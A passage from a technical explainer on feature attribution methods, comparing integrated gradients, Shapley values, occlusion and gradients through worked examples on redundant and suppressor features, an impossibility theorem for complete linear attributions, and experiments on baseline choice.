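$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x_{[x_i = \alpha x_i]}\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The square brackets mean that feature $i$ takes a new value while the others keep theirs. Like IG, occlusion gives a displacement times an average model sensitivity. The two differ only in the path, since occlusion moves one feature and holds the rest at their actual values, while IG moves all the features together.

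The five methods agree on every linear model, and some also agree on certain nonlinear networks. In ReLU networks, LRP matches gradient times input. DeepLIFT and IG with a zero baseline match them too if the network has no biases, the constants that neurons usually add to their inputs. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the straight line from zero to the input. Because all four methods do the same calculation on this network, their matching heatmaps don't corroborate one another.

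To see how the methods handle groups of features, Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any $n$ features to add up to the change in output when those $n$ features are set to zero together. Occlusion has the property for $n = 1$ by construction. IG with a zero baseline has it when $n$ is the total number of features, in which case the property is the same as completeness. None of the five methods has it for every $n$ unless the model is linear, because one number per feature cannot represent the joint effects of features. All five gave equivalent results on a very shallow classifier of film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of the others.

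### Redundant inputs and inputs that need each other

Suppose one spam filter flags a message that contains either of two words, and another flags a message only if it contains both. With 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the filters are

$$f_{\text{either}} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2, \qquad f_{\text{both}} = x_1 x_2$$

A message containing both words gives the input (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), both filters' outputs rise from 0 to 1, but for different reasons. Either word alone is sufficient in the first filter, while both are necessary in the second.

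IG's path passes through $(t, t)$ at time $t$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - t$ in the first filter and $t$ in the second, and both average 1/2 along the path. For the Shapley value, the word that switches first gets all the credit in the first filter, and the word that switches last gets all of it in the second. Averaging over the two orders gives each word 1/2 in both filters.

| Scores for the two words | Either suffices | Both required |
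|---|---|---|
| IG | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Gradient at the input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Occlusion (remove one word) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Add one word to the baseline | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

IG and the Shapley value do not distinguish redundant features from features that depend on each other. Deleting one word makes no difference to the output of the first filter and reduces the output of the second to 0, but a sender who sees a score of 1/2 might expect the deletion to halve the output. The gradient and occlusion distinguish the two filters because they measure whether each word was necessary, but they do not measure whether it was sufficient. In the first filter they give both words a score of 0, as they would if the filter flagged every message.

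With two on/off features, the Shapley value is the average of the last two rows of the table, and for these filters so is IG. Adding a word alone raises the output by 1 in the first filter and 0 in the second, while removing it lowers the output by 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The average is 1/2 in both cases, and reporting the two numbers separately would have preserved the reason for the score. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites a general version of this result, in which each term of the Shapley sum measures how far a feature is sufficient relative to one particular subset of the others. The final score adds these terms together, and an image has far too many to list. Samek and Müller note that heatmaps in general also leave unclear whether features matter on their own or only in combination.

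Reasons can also differ between two samples while a feature's score stays the same. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that returns "yes" when $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5. Applicants (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) both get a yes, with totals of 0.6 and 0.5. With a baseline of zero, IG attributes 0.1 of the total to $x_2$ in both cases. The first applicant would still have got a yes without $x_2$, but the second would not, so $x_2$ was necessary for only the second decision despite having the same score in both.

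Mothilal and colleagues also checked how often highly scored features are necessary or sufficient in models trained on income and credit data. Their necessity test changes only the chosen feature and counts how often the decision flips. Their sufficiency test holds that feature fixed, lets everything else change, and counts how often the decision stays the same. The top features from LIME and SHAP often did badly on both tests. On two of the three datasets, the researchers found more ways to flip a decision by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. Some of that gap is expected, since more features lie outside the top three than in it. They did not test IG, but there is little reason to expect it to do better, since it is close to SHAP on many models.

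### A feature that only cancels noise

A different difficulty comes from suppressor variables. Let $z$ be the quantity a model should predict, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let $n$ be unrelated noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The model receives

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

and computes $f = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$ exactly. No model could do better. But $x_2$ is pure noise, and someone who saw only $x_2$ could do no better than toss a coin.

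For $z = 1$ and $n = 3$, the input is (4, 3). From a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives 4 to $x_1$ and −3 to $x_2$. If the noise $n$ is −3 instead, the input is (−2, −3) and the scores are −2 and 3. Both scores change sign, even though the target and the output are 1 in both cases. Other methods give the following results for the input (4, 3).

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
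| IG, occlusion or Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | −3 |
| IG, baseline (3, 3) | 1 | 0 |
| Change needed to reach the nearest point with output 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Rise in mean squared error when the feature's weight is set to 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Covariance between the feature and the output | 1 | 0 |

The fourth row is a counterfactual explanation in which half of the change is to the noise. The fifth is a simple removal test, averaged over all the data. Without $x_2$, the model would return $z + n$, and its error would rise from 0 to 9, the variance of the noise. An attribution that highlights $x_2$ would therefore score as faithful on removal tests, and it is faithful in the sense that the model depends on $x_2$.

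*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the general case, in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. If $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise, the best possible classifier puts a weight on $x_2$ that is $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times its weight on $x_1$. As a result, the suppressor gets a nonzero score from the gradient, LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals, pixel flipping (the removal test above) and permutation tests, which shuffle a feature's values between samples. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve this, because the suppressor's weight can be larger than the informative feature's. When $c = 0.8$ and $s_1 = 3s_2$, it is 2.4 times as large in magnitude.

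IG is also on the list, but the formula Wilming and colleagues print for it contains squared feature values, which can't be right for a linear model. The correct score is the weight times the displacement, $w_2(x_2 - x'_2)$. It is zero only when the baseline has the same value of $x_2$ as the input, as in the third row of the table, where the baseline (3, 3) contains the same noise as the sample but no signal. Wilming and colleagues mention that a relative of LRP similarly avoids crediting suppressors by using the estimated noise as its reference point. Choosing such a reference point requires knowing which part of the input is noise, and that can't be determined from the model alone.

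Four of the measures studied give the suppressor a score of exactly zero, and all four use statistics of the training data. One of them, Pattern, is the covariance in the last row of the table. It gives every sample the same scores, so it describes the data and the model in general and does not explain an individual prediction.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-input linear model and notes that the issue extends to common methods for explaining complex models. Simulations with planted suppressors support this. Suppressors can be ordinary variables, such as a patient's sex. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a medical marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose the disease better by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex,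 even if sex has no bearing on who gets the disease.

### True to the model or true to the data

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (revised April 2026) that a score of −3 for $x_2$ is a mistake for most purposes. They propose a minimum requirement, called the statistical association property, that a feature may get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. IG, the gradient, LRP, LIME and SHAP all fail this requirement.

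The argument is based on how people use attributions. Doctors check whether the highlighted features make medical sense, scientists look for unknown associations, and others look for something they can change to improve an outcome. All these uses depend on the highlighted features being related to the target. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. If age is highlighted, a doctor who knows it is irrelevant to the disease may reject the model, and a researcher who doesn't know this may report age as a new risk factor.

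Haufe and colleagues even question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. If the noise in the example above rises by 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rise by 1 and the output stays the same. The output is statistically independent of $x_2$.

The reply is that an attribution should describe the model, and the model uses $x_2$. In a dispute about Shapley values, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) had already distinguished a property of an object in the world from the number that someone enters into the program. The number in the $x_2$ field affects the output even though the noise itself does not. If a clerk types 4 instead of 3, the output falls from 1 to 0, so a score of zero for $x_2$ would wrongly imply that the entry didn't matter.

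Janzing and colleagues also show that an attribution that follows the data instead can give credit to a feature the model does not use. Let $f = x_1$, and suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1) the output is 1/2 above its average. The conditional version of the Shapley value fills in missing features with values that are typical given the known ones, and it gives 1/4 to each feature. The interventional version draws the missing values without regard to the known ones and gives 1/2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

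Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. In a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean. This is also the IG score when the baseline is the average record, so IG belongs with the methods that are true to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to their means. Resetting the features ranked highest by interventional values lowered the predicted risk far more than resetting those ranked highest by conditional values. This is expected, because $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly the amount by which resetting feature $i$ lowers a linear model's output.

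In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. But interventional values did about as well when the model itself shared weight among correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas estimating the conditional values took six hours. So for discovery, it may be better to change the model than the attribution method.

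Conditional Shapley values do not meet Haufe and colleagues' requirement either. In the noise example they give $x_1$ about 0.71 and $x_2$ about 0.29, because knowing that $x_1 = 4$ leaves some doubt about $z$, which $x_2$ removes. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how this can mislead. In its example, a patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 140 after a carbohydrate intake of 20 points to diabetes, because a healthy patient would average 93 and a diabetic one 133. After an intake of 120 the averages are 133 and 173, so the same reading suggests good health. For a given reading, a model is right to predict a lower risk after a large breakfast, but a reader who took the negative score for carbohydrates as a medical fact would conclude that large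 breakfasts prevent diabetes.

Their remedy is to imagine setting the other features by hand instead of observing them. Breakfast then gets no credit, but the calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, and the score is now about diabetes rather than how the model reached its output.

Martin and Haufe concede that the statistical association property also has a weakness, because it considers features one at a time and misses what they do together. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each independently be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be their product. (The paper uses 0 and 1, for which the example doesn't work.) Neither feature alone carries any information about the target, so a method with this property couldn't credit either one, even though together they determine the target completely.

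The model side also has a weakness, because changing one input while holding the others fixed can create records that could never occur. Sarpong and Commey trace this objection to work on Shapley values in risk management. In the noise example, $x_1 - x_2$ is always 1 or −1 in real data. On IG's path from (0, 0) to (4, 3), the difference rises from 0 to 1, so every point except the last is impossible. This is harmless for a linear model, whose slopes are the same everywhere, but a neural network's slopes at impossible inputs may have little to do with anything it learned.

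Much of the disagreement disappears once the user's question is specific.

| What the user wants to know | What to use |
|---|---|
| Would a slightly different number in this field change the output? | The gradient |
| What would the output be with this field at its baseline value? | Occlusion |
| How does the gap between this output and the baseline output divide among the inputs? | IG or interventional Shapley values |
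| Does this feature, taken alone, carry information about the target? | A measure of association, such as Pattern for linear models |
| Would changing this feature in the world change the target? | An experiment, or knowledge of the causes |

Studying the model can answer the first three questions and studying the data can answer the fourth, but neither can answer the fifth. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values state whether they are interventional or conditional, because the two versions correspond to different questions.

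Answering some questions requires both the model and the data. A regulator who finds a nonzero IG score for sex in a hiring model might want to know whether the model discriminates. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be using sex to correct a test score for an irrelevant difference between men and women, which would make its output fairer. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights can have either effect, depending on how the features are related in the data. IG would return the same scores in both cases.

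## A proof that attributions can leave a user guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of inferring a model's behavior near the input from its IG scores, which are not slopes, is reliable for all models. Their theorem also covers interventional SHAP and every other attribution method that is complete and linear.

### A user who sees only the scores

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases within some neighbourhood of the input. The user knows what kind of model it is, say a ReLU network, but otherwise sees only the attribution $a(f)$. Any strategy for answering comes down to a function $h(a)$, the probability of saying "rising" after seeing $a$. Its worst-case true-positive and true-negative rates are

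$$\mathrm{TPR} = \inf_{f\ \text{rising}} h\big(a(f)\big), \qquad \mathrm{TNR} = \inf_{f\ \text{falling}} \Big(1 - h\big(a(f)\big)\Big)$$

The infimum is the lowest value over all models with that behaviour. A user who ignores the attribution and says "rising" 70% of the time has rates of 0.7 and 0.3. Pure guessing always gives rates that sum to 1, while a perfect strategy would give a sum of 2. The theorem is that the sum is at most 1 with a complete and linear method.

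The same framework applies to other pairs of behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues use it for spurious features, where the user asks whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore, and for recourse, where the user asks which way to change a feature to get a better outcome.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline, which can be a single reference input or a distribution of them, must have some weight outside the neighbourhood, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to represent piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks is.

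### Two models with the same score

One feature is enough to show how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

The second model, $g$, rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. For $g$, IG averages a slope of 3 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second. But the models' slopes at the input have opposite signs, 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$.

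A user who sees the score 1 says "rising" with some probability $q$, which must be the same for both models. That answer is correct for $f$ and wrong for $g$, so the true-positive rate is at most $q$, the true-negative rate is at most $1 - q$, and the two sum to at most 1. Telling the user the outputs at the input and the baseline wouldn't help, since the models agree there too.

Attributions can also fail to distinguish $f$ from $g$ when the models have many features. IG and SHAP give a score of zero to any feature a model ignores, so if $f$ and $g$ depend only on the first feature, both get the attribution (1, 0, …, 0). By linearity, adding the same function of the other features to both models adds the same scores to both attributions, so the attributions still match however complicated the added function is.

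The size of the score is no more reliable than its sign. A model that climbs from −99 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then stays flat gets a score of 100, although small changes to the feature at the input don't affect its output. Another model that falls from 1 to −24 and climbs back to 1 at the input gets a score of 0, although its slope there is 50. A near-zero Shapley value is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no effect, the conclusion that the clinical-trial study mentioned earlier drew from such a value.

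All these examples depend on being able to change the model away from the input. If the neighbourhood runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and the baseline is at 0.9, changes outside the neighbourhood cannot affect the score, which is $f(1) - f(0.9)$. This is positive for every model that rises throughout the neighbourhood and negative for every model that falls throughout it. When the baseline is a distribution, the theorem needs only a little of its weight to lie outside the neighbourhood, but the less there is, the more the model's output has to change there. With 1% of the weight outside, shifting the average baseline output by 1 means changing the model's output by 100 on that 1%.

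Some later accounts get the result wrong. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but IG has both. Their own theorem concerns models that predict equally well but get different scores, whereas $f$ and $g$ get the same score and behave differently. They show that when two features are strongly correlated, retraining can produce equally accurate models that rank them in opposite orders, so no fixed ranking can match every such model unless it allows ties. (They call a ranking without ties "complete", which is unrelated to attributions adding up.) They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

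### Why the gradient passes, and how often signs disagree

The plain gradient distinguishes $f$ from $g$, because it is 1 for one function and −1 for the other. The theorem does not apply to it because it is not complete. As the neighbourhood shrinks to a point, the gradient's sign determines whether the function is rising or falling there.

The gradient's advantage fades as the neighbourhood grows. A model's output might rise at $x = 1$, peak at 1.01 and fall from there to 1.2. The gradient at $x = 1$ is positive, but a user who raises the feature by 0.1 could lower the output. SmoothGrad averages gradients over a region, so it is better suited to questions about a finite range, provided that the width of the noise roughly matches the range.

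A method that gives up completeness can still fail to distinguish $f$ from $g$, though. Occlusion is not complete in general, but it gives both models a score of 1, because setting the feature to zero lowers each output from 1 to 0. Conditional Shapley values also fall outside the theorem, but with a single feature they are the same as interventional ones, so they fail to distinguish the models too.

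One objection is that $f$ and $g$ were chosen to make the attribution fail. With models drawn at random, the score can have the right sign more than half the time, though how often depends on the baseline.

For the quadratic model $f(x) = ax + bx^2$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the slope at the input $x = 1$ is $a + 2b$. If the baseline distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, the average baseline output is $b$, so the attribution score is $(a + b) - b = a$. The score and the slope have opposite signs about 35% of the time. With a single baseline at 0, the score is $a + b$, and the signs differ only about 10% of the time. That is much better than guessing, but not negligible for someone deciding which way to change a feature.

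### What a worst case says about trained models

The theorem limits what a strategy can guarantee. A strategy could give the right answer for 99% of the networks people train in practice and still have worst-case rates that sum to 1 or less, because a single pair like $f$ and $g$ is enough to bring the sum that low. The proof doesn't show how often training produces such pairs, and random quadratics don't show this either, because they are not trained networks.

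Some evidence suggests that trained models do bend in this way. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) examined a credit model built from decision trees. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit, and the model would approve them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could gain approval by changing income only if it fell by at least 581. These are individual cases, but nobody designed the model to produce them.

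Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on tabular and image data and explained individual test predictions. The tasks were recourse and detecting spurious features, and the correct answer to each can be calculated by running the model over the relevant range. They tested IG and SHAP, along with three methods the theorem does not cover (the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME).

The results are ROC curves, which plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the user's threshold for the score varies. Guessing produces a diagonal line. IG and SHAP could come close to that line on these trained networks, so the problem is not limited to hand-built functions. The paper gives no summary figure for the area under each curve, and the experiments are stronger as evidence that such failures happen than as a ranking of the five methods.

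### Restrictions that help

The proof needs models that can bend freely, but assuming that the real model's slope is limited is not enough to avoid its conclusion. Suppose no model may change by more than 1 per unit of the feature, and the neighbourhood is 0.8 to 1.2. One model falls by 0.2 between 0 and 0.8 and then rises with slope 1 through the input. Another rises by 0.2 between 0 and 0.8 and then falls with slope −1, and both receive a score of 0.

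The limit does make extreme scores informative. A model that falls with slope −1 throughout the neighbourhood loses 0.2 between 0.8 and 1 and can gain at most 0.8 before that, so its score can't exceed 0.6. A user who sees a score of 0.9 can therefore rule that model out. But the theorem takes the worst case over all models, and the limit doesn't exclude the pair of models with a score of 0.

Limiting the curvature works better. If the slope never changes by more than $M$ per unit, then with one feature, baseline 0 and input 1, the slope at the input differs from the score by at most $M/2$. So if $M$ is below 2, a score of 1 proves that the output is rising at the input. The model $g$ is far outside this limit. Even if its sharp corner were rounded off over a width of 0.1, its slope would change by about 40 per unit there.

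Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a version for many features. For a smooth model with inputs between 0 and 1, any attribution that is complete and linear, ignores unused features, and responds in a limited way to changes in the model equals the gradient times the displacement from the baseline, plus an error of at most

$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the largest curvature anywhere in the input space, and $L$ measures how strongly the attribution responds to a change in the model's output. The bound is informative for nearly linear models. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528, so $M$ would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing their corners, but the smoothed network's curvature increases as it gets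 closer to the original, so the bound grows without limit.

They conclude instead from their theorem that the usual axioms are too restrictive, because these axioms push every method towards gradient times input. Their alternative keeps linearity, drops completeness, and builds attributions from functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside. In the simplest version, a feature's score is the model's output with that feature fixed at its value, averaged over all values of the other features. On $f$ and $g$, the feature's score is again 1 for both.

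A more practical solution is to look at several attributions instead of one. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a blog post defending their use, points out that for additive models, plotting SHAP values against a feature's values reproduces the curve the model has learned. Here, at inputs of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, the scores are 0.9, 1 and 1.1 for $f$ but 1.1, 1 and 0.9 for $g$, so the user can tell which model they have. The post acknowledges that interactions between features make the plots harder to read. Even where the approach works, the user has in effect evaluated the model at three neighbouring points, which they could have done without SHAP.

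The post argues more broadly that a scenario in which a method misleads is no reason to abandon it if it does more good than harm. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the theorem as a reason to abandon all heatmaps. It is less convincing for a user who needs to know the sign of an effect for one particular person and can't tell whether the attribution is misleading in that case.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) offers what may be the most useful way to think about this. It treats an explanation as a statistic of a complicated function, comparable to the mean of a dataset. Two very different datasets can have the same mean, but the mean is still useful to statisticians who know which conclusions it can support. This view is compatible with the theorem, since $f(1) - f(0)$ correctly gives how much the output changed from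 the baseline.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation much simpler than its model must disagree with the model on some inputs, although an explanation of a limited region can be both simple and accurate there. But for $f$ and $g$, the single number conveys the distance from the baseline, when the user wanted a simpler message, "up" or "down".

### Running the model instead

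Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to solve it. For $f$ and $g$, one extra evaluation is enough, since at $x = 1.1$ $f$ returns 1.1 and $g$ returns 0.9. Haufe and colleagues also want researchers to define the problem before the method, and complain that methods such as LIME in effect define the problem they solve.

The number of evaluations needed to answer a question depends on how quickly the output can change. Suppose a feature ranges over an interval of length 1, the output changes by at most 10 per unit, and the user wants to find any value at which the output exceeds a threshold by 0.1 or more. The output must stay above the threshold for at least 0.01 on either side of such a value, so at least one of 50 evenly spaced evaluations will fall within that range. IG takes a comparable 20 to 300 steps but scores all the features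 at once. Scanning each of the 150,528 values in the colour image separately would take about 7.5 million evaluations.

Checking joint changes to several features takes far more evaluations. If the output can still change by at most 10 times the largest change in any feature, a grid over two features needs 2,500 points and a grid over ten needs about $10^{17}$. Without any limit on how fast the output changes, no finite number of evaluations can rule out a narrow spike between the tested points.

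The approach is practical for questions about single features, and Cheon and colleagues built it into a method for loan applicants. A feature's responsiveness score is the proportion of allowed changes to it that turn a rejection into an approval. In their example, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the application with two loans or with none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

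They compared this with the usual practice of sending rejected applicants a list of the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. With a logistic regression model on a home-equity credit dataset, 77% of the SHAP lists and 93% of the LIME lists contained no feature that could change the decision by itself. Those figures slightly understate how well the methods did, because only 41% of the rejected applicants could have reversed the decision by changing one feature. Another 37% needed to change two or more, and 22% could not reverse it. For applicants in the 41%, SHAP listed at least one useful feature about 55% of the time and LIME about 18%.

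The lists fail because a high attribution can belong to a feature that nobody can change, or to one that can't change enough to move the total past the threshold. Removing the unchangeable features raised the share of SHAP lists that included a useful feature from 23% to only 30%. On a dataset of German loans, the same step raised it from 0% to 35%, although 74% of the rejected applicants could have gained approval by changing a single feature. The impossibility theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the score inside a logistic regression is linear and cannot bend like $g$.

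Responsiveness scores avoid these errors because Cheon and colleagues list only features that they have checked by running the model. However, someone must specify which changes are allowed, and applicants who need to change two things at once get an empty list unless the lender searches for combinations.

Applicants can rarely run the model. They get a decision and an explanation from a lender, who may have reasons to choose an explanation that makes the lender look good. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether users could protect themselves by pooling their decisions and explanations and checking them for consistency, or by having an auditor do so. With many features, this can require an impractically large number of queries, especially when each explanation applies only to a small region, because few of the pooled cases are then close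 enough to contradict one another.

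## Experiments that vary the baseline, the path and irrelevant input changes

IG requires the user to choose a baseline and a path, and the trained model determines neither. Researchers have tested how much these choices matter by changing the baseline or the path, while keeping the model and the prediction fixed, and measuring how much the attribution changes. They have also altered inputs in ways that don't affect the prediction, and found that the attribution often changes anyway.

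### Why a black baseline ignores black pixels

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, used IG with a black baseline to explain why a classifier recognised a killer whale. The map did not highlight the black parts of the whale because the IG formula includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$. This factor is zero for any pixel that has the same colour in the picture and the baseline, so that pixel scores zero however strongly the model responds to it. With a white baseline, white pixels score zero for the same reason. In a medical model with an all-zero baseline, a blood sugar reading of 0 would score zero for a high-risk prediction, although such a reading would be fatal.

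Suppose a classifier detects a dark object and its output depends on one pixel, $f = 1 - x$, where $x$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the pixel is black, the output is 1. IG gives the pixel a score of 0 with a black baseline, 1 with a white one and 0.5 with a mid-grey one.

This follows from the baseline's role of representing missing information. If the baseline is black, black pixels count as missing and get no credit, even though they can be part of the object being classified, such as a whale.

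Sturmfels and colleagues considered several alternative baselines. One is the valid image farthest from the input, which never matches it but still contains a lot of information about it, much like a photographic negative. A blurred copy of the input removes detail in a way people find natural, but it biases attributions toward pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise has neither problem, though some of its pixels will match the input by chance. They also considered the average of the training images, which for the ImageNet photo collection is a uniform grey image. Sarpong and Commey note that such an average can lie close to the data and still be highly atypical.

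Averaging over many baselines reduces the accidents of any single one. Expected gradients draws them from a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The attributions then add up to the output at the input minus the average output over $D$. Someone still has to choose $D$, and averaging doesn't fully remove the blind spot. In the one-pixel example, with baselines spread evenly from black to white, a black pixel gets 0.5 but a mid-grey pixel gets 0, because the darker baselines cancel the lighter ones. For any linear model, expected gradients equals IG with the mean of $D$ as its baseline, so the blind spot moves from black to the mean. In nonlinear models the cancellation may not be exact.

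### How the baselines compare

The most useful comparison so far is Kavak and Wachinger's *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), because it varies the baseline and the path separately. They explained correct predictions by two classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,480 pictures of pets and 1,020 pictures of flowers. Some of the methods they tested use a generative model, a network that turns noise into pictures. Running this network in reverse on a photograph produces a matching noise image and a curved path between the two.

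The table gives averages over the six combinations of classifier and dataset. Deletion is the average class probability as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and insertion is the same average as they are added back. The last column is the correlation between the total score of a random set of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed.

| Method and baseline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
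|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 |
| Guided IG, black | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.062 |
| Blur IG, from a blurred copy | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.020 |
| Expected gradients, training images | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 |
| Curved path from matched noise (PixelDiT generator) | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 |
| IG, one random noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 |
| IG, average over 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 |

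Using a single noise image as the baseline instead of a black image halves the deletion score and requires no generative model. Kavak and Wachinger also shuffled the matched noise images so that each photograph got another photograph's baseline. Deletion scores improved in all 12 settings, which is strong evidence against the idea that each photograph needs its own matched baseline.

The best row had the advantage of using 16 times as many gradients as ordinary IG, because it used 16 baselines with 100 steps each. A single noise image did better than training images on deletion but worse on insertion.

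The test probably also favours noise baselines. Kavak and Wachinger filled in removed pixels with the average colour of the training set. On a linear model, the resulting drop in output equals the IG score from a baseline of that colour. Their noise is centred on mid-grey, which is close to the average colour of photographs, while scores from a black baseline depend on each pixel's distance from black. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a closer match between the baseline and the test. The best correlation was still low, at 0.207.

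### A baseline as a question

Defenders of IG can reply that choosing a baseline means choosing which comparison to explain, so two maps with different baselines may both be correct, like the two sets of scores for the linear model $2x_1 + x_2$ earlier. Sarpong and Commey mention choosing baselines whose output is meaningful, such as an example of a class the user wants to compare with. A lender could use the average approved applicant as the baseline, and the scores would then divide up the difference between the model's output for that applicant and its output for the one being explained.

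The reply is right about the arithmetic, and it works well when someone has a comparison in mind. It is less useful to a radiologist looking at a heatmap, because the heatmap may be based on how the X-ray differs from an all-black image, which is not a comparison radiologists are interested in.

Others have looked for a neutral baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define neutrality by the model's output instead of the picture, following an earlier proposal by Tan. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The algorithm has four steps:

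1. Start from the original picture and its predicted probabilities.
2. Mark out a series of intermediate predictions leading to equal probabilities. They lie on the shortest route under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard way to measure distance between probability distributions.
3. Adjust the picture a little at a time so that its prediction approximately follows the series, while limiting the size of each step and penalising speckle.
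4. Add up gradient times change in pixel value along the way, and reverse the sign so that the scores run from the endpoint to the original picture.

On ResNet-18, this raised the insertion score from IG's 0.415 to 0.492 and lowered the deletion score from 0.178 to 0.130. The clearest gain, from 0.443 to 0.597, was on Walker and colleagues' measure of whether the accumulated scores rise in step with the model's confidence. FRInGe's average on that measure beat those of ten existing methods on five of six networks. Martino and Tschiatschek didn't invent any of these measures, but they tuned FRInGe for each network on a combination of insertion, deletion and infidelity.

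Blur IG did even better, scoring 0.563 on insertion and 0.096 on deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest this is partly because their test removed pixels by blurring, which resembles Blur IG's own path. Kavak and Wachinger's results are consistent with this. Their test turned removed pixels grey, and Blur IG was far behind noise baselines.

A picture can get equal probabilities even when it contains strong evidence for each class. For example, a two-class model could give 50% each to cat and dog for a picture that shows both. Networks also respond to changes people can't see, so a picture can reach a neutral prediction while looking almost the same as before. This is one reason FRInGe needs its penalty on speckle. Without that penalty, its scores on insertion and on the measure by Walker and colleagues were worse on all six networks. The algorithm may also stop before reaching equal probabilities,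 in which case completeness holds only relative to the picture it reached.

### Noise and cancellation along the straight line

Changing the path only moves credit between features. Kavak and Wachinger point out that it has no effect on the attributions if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. The path matters only when features interact, as they nearly always do in an image classifier.

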